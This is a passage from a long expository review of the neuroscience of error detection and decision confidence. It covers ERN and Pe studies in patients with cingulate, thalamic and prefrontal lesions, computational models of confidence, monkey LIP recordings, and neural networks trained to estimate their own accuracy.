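V is the reward the person can expect, r is any reward received at that moment, and γ is a number just below 1 that slightly discounts later rewards. Someone who is usually right might start a trial with a V of 0.9. Once the brain has combined a copy of the command "press left" with the sight of a right-pointing arrow, V might drop to 0.1. No reward has arrived yet, so r is 0 and δ is about −0.8. According to Holroyd and Coles, midbrain neurons that release dopamine then briefly fire less, and this dip produces the ERN in the cingulate cortex.

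If this is correct, errors should produce a smaller ERN when people expect to make them. A person who is right only half the time starts with a V of 0.5, so the same mistake gives a δ of about −0.4. The evidence is mixed. *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage* cites one study that found a smaller ERN in people who made more errors and another that did not. It found no reliable relation between error rate and ERN size in its own 34 participants.

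The two accounts are partly compatible. The reward account does not specify how the brain works out that "press left" was a bad command, and conflict between responses could be part of the answer. Both accounts need information about the person's response and the correct response to reach the same place within a fraction of a second. Both also imply that the signal should lead to some adjustment, but neither requires the person to notice anything.

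### Neurons that respond to errors

Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. To study single neurons, researchers have worked with people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted fine electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 2019, Fu and colleagues gave such patients a Stroop task, in which they had to identify the ink colour of a word that sometimes spelled a different colour. Some neurons in the pre-supplementary motor area and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex changed their firing after errors, before any feedback. This response appeared about 50 milliseconds earlier in the pre-supplementary motor area than in the cingulate cortex, and on individual trials it varied with the size of an ERN recorded inside the brain. In the cingulate cortex, the strength of this correlation predicted how much the patients slowed down on the next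 trial.

Three years later, Fu and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex while patients did two tasks. Some neurons responded to errors and others to conflict, either in one task or in both. This fits poorly with the idea that the brain's error signal is only a conflict signal. It also suggests that the region can register errors in both a general and a task-specific form.

Monkeys have similar neurons. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes recordings from monkeys that had to cancel a planned eye movement when a stop signal appeared. Some neurons in the cingulate cortex and in the supplementary eye field, a nearby region that helps control eye movements, became active after errors, and neither what the monkeys saw nor how they moved could explain this activity. These recordings are good evidence that error detection occurs in the medial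 frontal cortex, but they cannot show whether noticing an error depends on this detection.

### Noticing errors without the early signal

In healthy people, some experiments find a larger ERN for noticed errors than for unnoticed ones, while others find no difference. Even a clear difference would not show that the ERN helps people notice errors, as Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) explain in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*. Uncertainty about which response was right, as with a blurred or very brief stimulus, shrinks the ERN and also makes errors harder to notice, so a smaller ERN can accompany unnoticed errors without causing them to be missed. A better test is to find people who have lost the ERN and ask them about their errors.

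Two earlier studies had each done half of this test. In 2004, Stemmer and colleagues recorded from the scalps of five patients with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which lies in front of the dorsal part. According to Pezzetta and colleagues, three patients produced no ERN, and the other two produced it in only one of two versions of a flanker task. But Stemmer and colleagues did not report measuring whether the patients knew about their errors.

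Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, measured this, but without recording brain activity. They studied five patients with damage centred on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and 19 healthy people. In one version of a flanker task, participants pressed an extra key whenever they thought they had made an error. The four patients who could do this version reported 43% of their errors and the healthy group 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the gap was large and there were only four patients, this result is little evidence that the patients' awareness of their errors was normal.

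In another version, participants had to correct their errors as fast as they could. The patients corrected about as many as the healthy group (66% against 68%), but took 709 milliseconds on average, compared with 223. All five were slow to correct errors, by more than their general slowness would explain. They also tended to be certain of wrong answers in a memory task, although only three made enough such mistakes to count. Modirrousta and Fellows concluded that the region is necessary for anticipating errors quickly but not for recognising them afterwards.

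Maier and colleagues also objected that three of the four patients who reported errors had damage mainly on the left side, so the intact right side might have preserved both their awareness and their ERN. Two patients in another study, each with one-sided damage to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, had a normal ERN. Modirrousta and Fellows had therefore tested awareness without showing that the ERN was gone, while Stemmer and colleagues, who had shown that it was gone, hadn't tested awareness.

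Maier and colleagues measured both in the same 21 men. Seven had damage from burst blood vessels to the rostral anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seven had had strokes outside the frontal lobes, and seven were healthy. Each did 512 flanker trials. Half a second after every response, a question mark appeared, and the participant said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong). Participants had to answer on every trial, so they couldn't pass over an error by doing nothing.

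| | Cingulate damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early voltage on errors (µV) | −3.7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| Early voltage on correct responses (µV) | −1.9 | +4.4 | +5.2 |
| Difference (µV) | −1.8 | −10.6 | −9.6 |
| Error-reporting score (50 = guessing, 100 = perfect) | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Change in error rate after an error (percentage points) | +1.8 | −3.5 | −3.7 |

The men with cingulate damage had lost most of the early difference between wrong and right responses, but they reported their errors as well as the others did. Their Pe was also comparable, which fits its closer link with awareness. They spontaneously corrected about as many errors as the other groups and slowed down about as much after errors. The other two groups made fewer errors on the trial after a mistake, but the men with cingulate damage did not, despite slowing down.

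Their voltage on errors was close to normal. As in the cerebellar stroke patients, the difference between errors and correct trials had shrunk because a dip also appeared on correct trials. Maier and colleagues suggest that the dorsal cingulate cortex may produce this dip unless other regions signal that the response was correct. If the dip itself made people feel that they had erred, these men should often have called correct responses wrong, but they did not.

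Maier and colleagues favour the idea that the brain keeps processing the display after a response, then compares the response this processing supports with the one already made. If the two differ, the person notices the error. This comparison could happen well after the ERN.

The damaged areas were also similar in size, averaging 48 cubic centimetres in the cingulate group and 44 in the other patient group. Damage elsewhere left the early signal at full strength, so the loss of the signal depended on where the damage was, not on how much tissue was missing.

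The finding about awareness is less secure than the one about the signal. Scores were so close to perfect that a small deficit would be hard to see, and with seven people per group a moderate one could go undetected. The early difference also didn't vanish completely. The finding that patients didn't improve after errors is based on only six of them, because one corrected every error and had to be left out of that analysis. Maier and colleagues take this finding to mean that the early signal causes useful adjustments. But the same damage could affect the signal and the adjustments separately, perhaps by making errors matter less to the person.

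Even so, a similar pattern appears in other patients. Pezzetta and colleagues reviewed studies of neurological disorders and found that most patient groups had a reduced ERN and most had a normal Pe. For example, most studies of traumatic brain injury found a reduced ERN, but none found a reduced Pe.

Damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex is an exception. In *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing*, Ullsperger and von Cramon tested seven patients with such damage and nine with damage to the basal ganglia. Both signals were smaller than normal in both groups. Another study found that damage to the outer prefrontal cortex reduced awareness of errors. This region may hold the rule that matches responses to stimuli, and both the fast and slow comparisons would be impaired without that rule.

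### Damage to the thalamus

In 2011, Seifert and colleagues gave a flanker task to 15 patients with thalamic damage and 16 healthy people. The patients were about as fast and accurate as the healthy group but had a smaller ERN. When asked to press a button after each error, they signalled 39% of their errors, compared with 85% in the healthy group.

*Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage*, the antisaccade study of thalamic strokes, found a difference in the same direction. The six patients reported 7.7% of their errors, and the 28 healthy people reported 22.4%. One patient reported 35% and accounts for much of the 7.7%, while each of the other five reported less than 5%. Yet the patients quickly moved their eyes to the correct side after 76% of their errors, much like the healthy group (81%). They seem to have corrected many errors they never reported, as Pinet and Nozari's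 typists sometimes did.

Participants in both studies were told to press a button only when they noticed an error. A slow or tired patient may notice an error and not bother to press, or may run out of time before the next trial. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) raise this objection in *Error awareness and the insula* and answer it with the Pe. Seifert's patients had a significantly smaller Pe than healthy people. If they had noticed their errors and simply not pressed the button, their Pe should have been normal.

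This reply is reasonable but not decisive. Pezzetta and colleagues list the Pe in the same patients as normal. Klein and colleagues are probably more reliable here, because Ullsperger co-wrote both their paper and the original study, and because Pezzetta's table also misreports Maier's patients as having no post-error slowing. But even if the Pe is smaller in these patients, that has more than one possible cause. Researchers usually average the Pe over many trials, aligned to the moment of the response. If a patient notices some errors quickly and others slowly, the waves will not line up and their average will be smaller, even if every error produces a full-sized wave. The Pe also seems to follow the timing of the button press that signals an error, so a difference in pressing might affect it. A task that requires an answer on every trial, like the one Maier and colleagues used, would be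 a better test.

Klein and colleagues also reanalysed Seifert's patients by which part of the thalamus was damaged. Patients with damage focused on the mediodorsal nucleus, which is densely connected to the prefrontal cortex, had no Pe, but their ERN was less affected. Patients with damage further forward and to the side, in nuclei that carry signals from the basal ganglia towards the cingulate cortex, had the opposite pattern. This is a double dissociation that uses the same measures in both groups, unlike the pair of prefrontal studies of memory judgments. If it holds up, the two signals depend on partly separate routes through the thalamus.

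The patients in the antisaccade study support only half of this. The two with a clearly reduced ERN both had damage to the ventrolateral nucleus, roughly as the reanalysis predicts. But one of them had no mediodorsal damage and still reported only 2.4% of errors, while the patient who reported 35% had damage only to the mediodorsal nucleus. The study had six patients and relied on a button that even healthy participants rarely pressed, so it cannot refute the reanalysis, but it is a good reason not to rely on the reanalysis until someone repeats it with more patients.

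### What makes an error noticeable

Klein and colleagues describe awareness of errors as the result of accumulating evidence. Some of this evidence comes from the early signal, and more comes from the feel of the movement, the sight of its result and bodily changes such as a slowing heartbeat. The person notices the error when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose a person notices an error when the evidence for it reaches a threshold of 10. In a flanker task, the early signal might add 3, continued processing of the arrows 8 and the feel of the finger 4, for a total of 15. Someone without the early signal still reaches 12 and notices the error. A brief glance in the wrong direction provides much less evidence, so an antisaccade error might add 3, 7 and 1 from the corresponding sources. That total of 11 falls to 8 without the early signal, and the error goes unnoticed. These numbers are invented,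 but they show how the same loss could affect awareness in one task and not in another.

This explains Maier's results quite well and could explain why thalamic patients missed so many errors in the antisaccade task. It does not explain why Seifert's patients missed so many in a flanker task, where they should have had plenty of other evidence. Either thalamic damage removes more than the early signal, or the patients noticed more errors than they reported.

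The timing of brain activity also suggests that awareness comes later than the ERN. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020) had people classify numbers under several rules at once, a task so hard that people failed to notice about 42% of their errors. The researchers then trained a computer program to tell noticed errors from unnoticed ones using brain activity recorded from 32 people. The program was most accurate about 258 milliseconds after the response, during the Pe, but even then it was right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ERN was somewhat larger for noticed errors, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

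Researchers most often associate noticing errors with the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain. It receives information about the state of the body, including the heartbeat. In an early antisaccade study, the front of the insula was the only region whose activity distinguished noticed errors from unnoticed ones. Dali, Brosnan and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, tested 402 people, who had to hold back a key press whenever a colour word appeared in its own colour. The insula was more active for noticed errors, but so were the anterior cingulate cortex and 15 other clusters. Earlier studies of 13 and 16 people had found no cingulate difference, probably because they were too small.

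In the larger study, participants showed that they had noticed an error by pressing a different button on the next trial, so noticed and unnoticed errors were also followed by different actions. The largest cluster of differences in brain activity was in a region that processes touch and movement of the right hand, which they used to respond. Some of the other differences may also reflect the button press rather than awareness. The scans also don't show whether the insula's activity helps produce awareness or follows from the bodily reaction to an error that the person has already noticed.

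### Different circuits for different abilities

The fast signal depends most clearly on particular circuits. The medial frontal cortex probably generates it, but distinguishing wrong from right responses also requires input from the rostral cingulate cortex, the outer prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, with a contribution from the cerebellum. The connections seem to matter too. Pezzetta and colleagues describe a study of 11 people with sickle cell disease who had damage to the frontal white matter, the long fibres that link regions. Their ERN was smaller than in 11 people who had the disease without such damage, although the two groups were equally fast and accurate. This is close to the test of cutting a connection while leaving both ends in place, although disease causes much less precise damage than a cut would.

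Adjusting after an error involves more than one ability. Damage to the rostral cingulate cortex removed the gain in accuracy after errors but not the slowing, and damage to the dorsal cingulate cortex delayed corrections without making them rarer. Some adjustments may also depend on awareness. In Kirschner and colleagues' experiment, healthy people slowed down after errors they had noticed but not after errors they had missed. Dali and colleagues found more slowing after unnoticed errors, but their task was poorly suited to measuring it because pressing a button to report noticed errors interfered with the next few trials. The medial frontal cortex seems to matter most for making adjustments fast and useful.

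Unlike the early error signal, noticing an error has no single source. People can still notice their errors when the early signal is severely damaged, probably because several kinds of evidence can alert them. The outer prefrontal cortex and the thalamus are the best candidates for structures that noticing requires. The insula is also plausible, but the right lesion evidence is still lacking. Whether "error detection needs the cingulate cortex" therefore depends on what "error detection" means. The claim is well supported if it means telling wrong responses from right ones within 100 milliseconds, and partly supported if it means doing better next time. If it means being able to say "I got that wrong", the claim is probably false of the rostral cingulate cortex, but nobody has yet tested awareness in enough patients with damage to the dorsal cingulate cortex on both sides.

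## How a brain can compute confidence

Confidence runs on a scale from being sure one is wrong to being sure one is right, and noticing an error is at the bottom end. Most everyday confidence lies higher up, as when a person picks an answer and feels fairly sure or only slightly sure of it. This kind of confidence may not need a separate circuit, because the evidence behind a decision already indicates how likely the decision is to be right.

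### Reading confidence from the decision

Take the task with the drifting dots again, and call the internal evidence on a trial x. Put the criterion at 0, so that the bell curve for rightward displays is centred on d′/2 and the one for leftward displays on −d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two directions are equally common, the probability that the dots moved right is the height of the right-hand curve at x, divided by the two heights added together:

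P(right | x) = exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / [exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) + exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2)]

Most of this cancels once the squares are multiplied out, leaving 1/(1 + exp(−d′x)). The person says "right" when x is above 0 and "left" when it is below, and the two cases mirror each other. For either answer, then, the probability of being right is:

confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−d′·|x|))

With a d′ of 2, evidence of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73 and evidence of 1.5 gives 0.95. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this a first-order model because a single internal state supports both the choice and the confidence in it. The brain would only have to register how far the evidence lies from the criterion and have learned how reliable such evidence is.

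Even such a simple system can distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones. Errors happen when noise pushes the evidence across the criterion, usually only a short way, so confidence in errors tends to be low. With a d′ of 2, about 82% of correct answers have a confidence above 0.73, but only 42% of errors do. The model also reproduces a pattern that researchers often find in people and animals. As the dots become easier to read, confidence in correct answers rises and confidence in errors falls. Fleming and Daw show that more complicated models produce this pattern too, so researchers can't tell from the pattern alone how a brain computes confidence.

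In this model, confidence never falls below one half, because the distance |x| is never negative. If the evidence had favoured the other answer, the person would have given that answer. A first-order system can therefore be unsure, but it cannot conclude that it has just made an error. Making the system larger might raise d′ and so make its confidence more informative, but confidence would still never fall below one half. People often do conclude that they have just made an error, as the typists and the patients in flanker tasks did, so human brains must have something more than a first-order system.

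### Evidence that arrives after the decision

A brain might compute confidence by taking more time. In the drift diffusion model, a widely used account of decisions, noisy evidence adds up over time until the total reaches a threshold for one of the answers. Miyoshi and colleagues illustrate it with a judgment of whether dots are moving left or right. Each step of evidence averages +0.005 for rightward motion and −0.005 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and thresholds at +2 and −2. Here the running total equals the logarithm of the odds that the dots are moving right, so every decision has the same probability of being correct, 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. The model accounts for choices and their timing, but in this form it can't explain why confidence varies between decisions.

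Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed in 2010 that evidence keeps accumulating for a while after the decision and that confidence depends on where the total ends up. *dynConfiR*, a software package for fitting models of this kind, gives the formula as:

c = R × (X(T + τ) − start)

T is the time of the decision, τ is the extra time, X is the total at the end of the extra time, and R is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Confidence, c, is high if the total has moved further in the direction of the chosen answer. If c is negative, the total has crossed back past its starting point and now favours the other answer.

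Suppose that in Miyoshi and colleagues' example the dots are moving left, but noise takes the total to +2 and the person answers "right". Over the next 400 steps, the total falls by an average of 2, to 0, with a standard deviation of 2. It therefore ends below 0 after half of such errors. After correct "right" answers, the total averages +4 and ends below 0 only about 2% of the time. If the accumulator keeps running after the answer, it can therefore detect its own mistake. Maier and colleagues favoured a similar explanation for their patients, who still noticed their errors despite losing most of the early error signal.

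Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015) report experimental support for this idea in *Post choice information integration*. When they changed what people could see after making a choice, how well confidence tracked accuracy also changed. The later evidence could not have affected the choice, so it must have affected confidence directly. Evidence can also arrive late without any change to the display, because some of what the eyes have taken in is still on its way to the decision stage when the person responds.

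This late evidence may explain a conflict between earlier experiments, according to *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*. When people rated their confidence after deciding, their confidence in errors fell as the stimulus became clearer. When they gave the rating and the decision in a single response, their confidence in errors rose instead. A single response leaves no time for late evidence to affect the rating, so the total evidence is always at the threshold, and only the time taken to reach it differs between trials. Clear stimuli lead to faster responses, including faster errors, and people tend to be more confident in fast responses.

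*Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* points out, however, that in many perceptual tasks confidence rises as the stimulus gets clearer, for errors as well as for correct answers, and that Pleskac and Busemeyer's original model cannot produce this pattern. One newer model in *dynConfiR* can, because it adds a separate running estimate of how visible the stimulus is. In this model, a person may feel confident partly because the display looked clear, whichever answer they gave. Miyoshi and colleagues also cite evidence that the brain starts computing confidence while the decision is still forming. Late evidence therefore seems to be a cause of confidence, but probably not the only one.

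### A second signal

Fleming and Daw offer another way past the limit. They propose that one brain can contain two roles, which they illustrate with two people watching the same display. The actor chooses an answer. The rater sees that answer and estimates how likely it is to be right. Because their views of the display are similar but not identical, the rater may have good reason to think that the actor is wrong.

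In their second-order model, the true direction d is +1 for right and −1 for left. It produces two noisy signals, X_act for the decision and X_conf for the confidence judgment. Both have an average of d. Their standard deviations are σ_act and σ_conf, and the correlation between them is ρ. The action a is "right" if X_act is above 0 and "left" otherwise. The confidence stage has no direct access to X_act, but it has X_conf and knows the action:

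P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

Confidence is this probability for the direction that the person chose. The first term on the right is how well the second signal fits each direction. The second is how likely the decision stage was to choose that action, given the direction and the second signal. It can be worked out from the bell curve Φ, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value:

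P("left" | X_conf, d) = Φ(−m/s), where m = d + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − d) and s = σ_act√(1 − ρ²)

Here m is the best guess at X_act and s is the uncertainty that remains.

In one of Fleming and Daw's own settings, both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.6. The decision stage has a d′ of 2, as before. The dots move right, but X_act happens to be −0.3, so the person answers "left". X_conf is +1.

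| | If the dots moved right | If the dots moved left |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the second signal alone | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Best guess at X_act (m) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the decision stage would answer "left" | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Final probability | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Confidence in the answer "left" is 0.34, so the person should report a probable error. A first-order system with the same X_act would have had 0.65 confidence in the same wrong answer. With these settings, the second-order model assigns confidence below 0.5 to about 30% of its errors and about 3% of its correct answers.

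The action itself counts as evidence here. Based on the second signal alone, the chance that "left" was right would be only 0.12. Including the choice of "left" raises it to 0.34, because the decision stage is usually right. Even when X_conf is exactly 0 and gives no information about the direction, confidence is about 0.7.

This leads to a prediction that neither of the simpler models makes. Confidence ratings should distinguish right from wrong answers better when people give them after choosing rather than before, and should also be lower overall. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Ratings given after the decision were more informative. They were also lower overall, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* later reported higher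 metacognitive efficiency in two experiments when people had information about their own action, but lower confidence in only one. So the evidence is stronger for more informative ratings than for lower overall confidence.

These results don't completely rule out the post-decision model. A system that retains all the evidence behind its decision learns nothing from knowing its action, but if some of that evidence fades, the action provides information about what was lost. Fleming and Daw treat both simpler models as special cases of theirs. If ρ is 1 and the two standard deviations are equal, the two signals are identical and the model becomes first-order.

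In the second-order model, if the noise in each signal stays the same but the two signals become more correlated, self-monitoring gets worse, because the second signal shares more of the first one's mistakes. An older model of confidence in memory predicts the opposite. It also draws two samples of evidence, but it compares the second with fixed cut-offs instead of using it to infer how the first went wrong. Experiments could test which model is right. Fleming and Daw's result suggests that the independence of the signals matters as well as their precision when designing a self-monitoring system.

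### One signal in the parietal cortex

Recordings from neurons can help show how brains actually compute confidence. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct eye movements. Two monkeys watched moving dots for between 100 and 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, looked at one of two targets to indicate the direction. A correct answer earned them a drink. On half the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and looking at it earned a guaranteed drink about 80% as large. Ignoring the short time-out that followed errors, a monkey would do best to take this sure bet whenever its chance of being right was below about 80%. For a first-order system with a d′ of 2, the chance is that low when the evidence is within 0.69 of the criterion.

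The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined the bet, they were more accurate than on trials where it was not offered, at almost every level of difficulty. The same was true when Kiani and Shadlen repeated identical displays. The monkeys must therefore have used something that varied inside them from trial to trial, not just what they had learned about which displays are hard.

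Many LIP neurons fire faster as evidence builds up for a target in their part of the visual field, and slower as it builds up for the opposite target. In the 70 neurons that Kiani and Shadlen analysed, firing rates were in between on trials where the monkey went on to choose the sure bet. The rates were already in between before the sure-bet target appeared, when the monkey could not know whether the bet would be offered. Averaging trials with high rates and trials with low rates could also give a middle value, but then the rates would have been widely spread, and they were not. Random fluctuations in a single neuron's firing also helped predict whether the monkey would take the sure bet, even after Kiani and Shadlen accounted for the strength and direction of the motion.

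A diffusion model with three adjustable parameters explained the monkeys' behaviour. It calculates the chance of being right from the accumulated evidence and the time taken. Time matters because trials vary in difficulty, and evidence that accumulated slowly probably came from weak motion. After the model was fitted to other parts of the data, its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in the monkeys' accuracy on trials where they declined the bet.

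Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the same neurons represent the decision and the certainty about it, and that monitoring certainty in this task needs no special metacognitive explanation. Their results are good evidence that a shared signal is enough for betting of this kind, but weaker evidence about self-monitoring in general. A monkey that takes the sure bet never reports a direction, so the task doesn't require it to judge an answer already given or detect an error. Some other circuit must also turn intermediate firing into a choice of the third target. Kiani and Shadlen think that LIP passes the information to regions that anticipate rewards.

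More recent work supports the link between LIP and confidence. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded from populations of LIP neurons while monkeys responded in their own time. Shortly before the response, neurons representing one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct. If each decision simply stopped at a fixed threshold, their firing should have been the same whether the choice was right or wrong. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* found that using light to silence a cluster of motion-sensitive neurons earlier in the visual pathway temporarily shifted both choices and confidence. All three models predict that tampering with the input will affect both, so this result does not help choose between them.

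### Signs of a separate readout

Other findings fit better with a stage that serves confidence but not the decision. Fleming and Daw describe a 2013 study by Komura and colleagues of the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the cortex. The firing of pulvinar neurons in monkeys varied with how likely the animals were to opt out of a motion judgment. When the researchers temporarily silenced these neurons with a drug, the monkeys opted out more often but judged the motion as well as before. (Researchers have reported something similar for the orbitofrontal cortex in rats.) The pulvinar signal evidently affected opting out but was not needed for the decision. Still, the monkeys could simply have become more cautious. Showing that their self-monitoring was worse would require evidence that their opt-outs no longer tracked how likely they were to be wrong.

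Boldt and Yeung found in 2015 that patterns in people's scalp recordings that distinguished errors from correct responses also predicted how confident people were in their correct responses. This would be expected if noticing errors and feeling unsure lie on one scale, as they do in the post-decision and second-order models. The finding does not show whether that scale depends on a separate signal.

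Brain scans have been less helpful. Jaeger, Glim and colleagues (2020), in *Segregated Co-activation Patterns in the Emergence of Decision Confidence During Visual Perception*, scanned 24 people who looked for a gap in a briefly shown honeycomb shape and rated how sure they were. Activity that varied with confidence fell into three clusters: one mainly in the right frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, one mainly on the left, and one in the cerebellum. People with higher metacognitive efficiency had a stronger effect in the right-sided cluster. But each person did only 400 trials, and Rahnev found that efficiency scores based on that many trials were not very stable from day to day. A region whose activity follows confidence may also just be responding to a judgment made elsewhere.

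### Networks that learn confidence

Researchers can build an artificial network without a separate confidence pathway and test what it can do. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* (2020) trained a network on the monkeys' betting task. Like the monkeys, the network took the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief.

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained ordinary image-recognition networks on handwritten digits or photographs of common objects, with varying contrast and added noise. Each network had one main body that processed the image and two small output layers, one to name what the image showed and the other to estimate the probability that this answer was correct. During training, the target for the second output was 1 if the answer was right and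 0 if it was wrong. The networks' confidence therefore came from explicit training to predict whether their answers were correct, not from learning to make decisions alone. Another version, which judged the tilt of a striped patch, had no such target and instead received a reward for correct answers and a smaller, guaranteed one for opting out.

Like people and animals, all the versions were more confident when both the contrast and the noise in an image were raised so that accuracy stayed the same. This bias had looked like a flaw in how brains compute confidence, since it seems to give too much weight to evidence for the chosen answer and too little to evidence against it. Webb and colleagues showed that the bias depends on experience. It was about five times as large when only contrast varied during training, reversed when only noise varied, and disappeared when the ratio of contrast to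 noise was fixed. When clear things are usually high in contrast, contrast is a sensible cue to whether one is right.

To see how the networks did this, Webb and colleagues examined the last layer before the outputs in networks that chose between two digits. Two patterns of activity accounted for more than 97% of the variation in that layer. One predicted the decision, and the other predicted confidence and was close to the absolute value of the first. The networks had learned something very like |x|, the distance from the criterion in the first-order model, without anyone building it in. This is good evidence that graded confidence doesn't need a dedicated evidence pathway, although these networks did need an output for confidence or an option to bet on, and training that rewarded its use.

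Such a network should also share the first-order limit. Its confidence and decision outputs use the same internal state, so when there are two possible answers and that state favours the other one, the network would normally have chosen it. Webb and colleagues note that their model lacks feedback connections and recurrence, which would let later activity influence earlier stages, and suggest that a recurrent version could take in evidence after a decision.

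### What damage should do

The models predict different effects of damage. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly in the prefrontal cortex, using lesions and magnetic stimulation. A pure first-order system has no separate confidence circuit to damage. Anything that degrades the evidence makes both decisions and confidence worse, so d′ and meta-d′ fall together and their ratio stays about the same.

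The first-order model is harder to refute if another region reads the evidence from the decision circuit and adds noise. Damage to this region would make confidence less informative without affecting decisions, even though the brain has only one source of evidence. The readout could not support error detection, either before or after the damage. The original evidence always favored the chosen answer, so a noisy copy of it never justifies a confidence below one half.

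In the post-decision model, damage that stopped evidence from accumulating at the moment of choice would also leave decisions intact. The person would no longer notice errors or change their mind, and having more time before rating their confidence would not help. Their confidence would be the same on every trial if it depended only on the total evidence accumulated, but it would still vary somewhat if it also depended on the time taken to decide.

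The second-order model allows more than one kind of impairment. Adding noise to X_conf lowers metacognitive sensitivity and makes errors harder to detect, without making decisions worse. If X_conf were lost completely, the person could do no better than base their confidence on their usual accuracy, so someone with a d′ of 2 would be about 84% sure of every answer. Someone who did not realise that X_conf had become unreliable would keep trusting it and give badly miscalibrated confidence ratings. Damage might also leave the confidence stage with only a copy of the decision signal. That person would still feel more sure of some answers than others but would stop noticing errors.

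Webb and colleagues damaged their networks in several ways. Reducing activity in the first layer to 1% of normal left decisions fairly good, but confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This resembles blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can make accurate guesses about things they say they cannot see. So damage far from any confidence circuit can produce what looks like a selective impairment of confidence. Adding random noise to the last layer before the outputs also lowered meta-d′ more than d′, probably because that layer represents the decision and confidence in different patterns of activity, and noise in either pattern affects confidence. However, a simulated lesion of the same layer did not impair confidence selectively. Webb and colleagues see this as a shortcoming of their model, since some brain lesions do.

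A patient whose confidence becomes less informative while their decisions stay the same would therefore be evidence against the pure first-order model, but would not show that confidence draws on separate evidence. A better test would also vary what the patient can see after responding and have them report their errors. If late evidence still improved their confidence and let them catch mistakes, the damage probably did not stop evidence from accumulating. If they kept their graded confidence but could no longer catch mistakes, a noisy readout alone would not explain the loss.

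## Prefrontal damage and the accuracy of confidence

Researchers have mostly looked for a separate confidence circuit in the prefrontal cortex, the large part of the frontal lobes in front of the areas that control movement. *Thinking about thinking* (2018) pooled 47 brain imaging studies and found that parts of the inner and outer surfaces of the prefrontal cortex were consistently active when people judged their own performance. The anterior and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex come up especially often. The anterior prefrontal cortex is right behind the forehead and corresponds roughly to area 10 in the standard numbering of cortical areas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is further back, on the upper outer side.

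Healthy people with more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex tend to have higher metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) in visual tasks. In memory tasks, efficiency is more closely linked to grey matter on the inner side of the parietal lobe. These correlations don't show whether confidence depends on either region, so researchers have studied patients with brain damage, people given magnetic stimulation, and monkeys.

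### Impaired confidence after prefrontal damage

In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) compared seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex to 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. All the patients had had surgery for tumours, epilepsy or both at least six months earlier.

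In the perceptual task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds. Participants chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence on a sliding scale from 1 to 6. The choice got harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each error, which kept accuracy similar across the groups. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs and rated their confidence the same way. Each task had 200 trials.

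| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: correct answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Perception: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Perception: efficiency (meta-d′/d′) | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Memory: efficiency (meta-d′/d′) | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients judged the dots as accurately as everyone else and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right. The 95% interval for their perceptual efficiency was 0.28 to 0.64, below the healthy group's interval of 0.75 to 1.02. They got about 66% of the answers right, but their confidence ratings were roughly as informative as those of an ideal observer who got 57% right. Their interval for memory was 0.78 to 1.29, which includes the ideal value of 1.

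The prefrontal patients differed clearly from healthy people (p = 0.001), but their difference from the temporal patients was borderline (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). The temporal patients are the better comparison because they had also had brain surgery. The median lesion was about 50 cubic centimetres in the prefrontal group and 45 in the temporal group, but a few very large lesions raised the prefrontal average to 98. Adjusting for lesion size, IQ and sex did not change the result. The damage also extended beyond the anterior region, and in several patients it reached the white matter beneath, so the study cannot show exactly which tissue or connections mattered.

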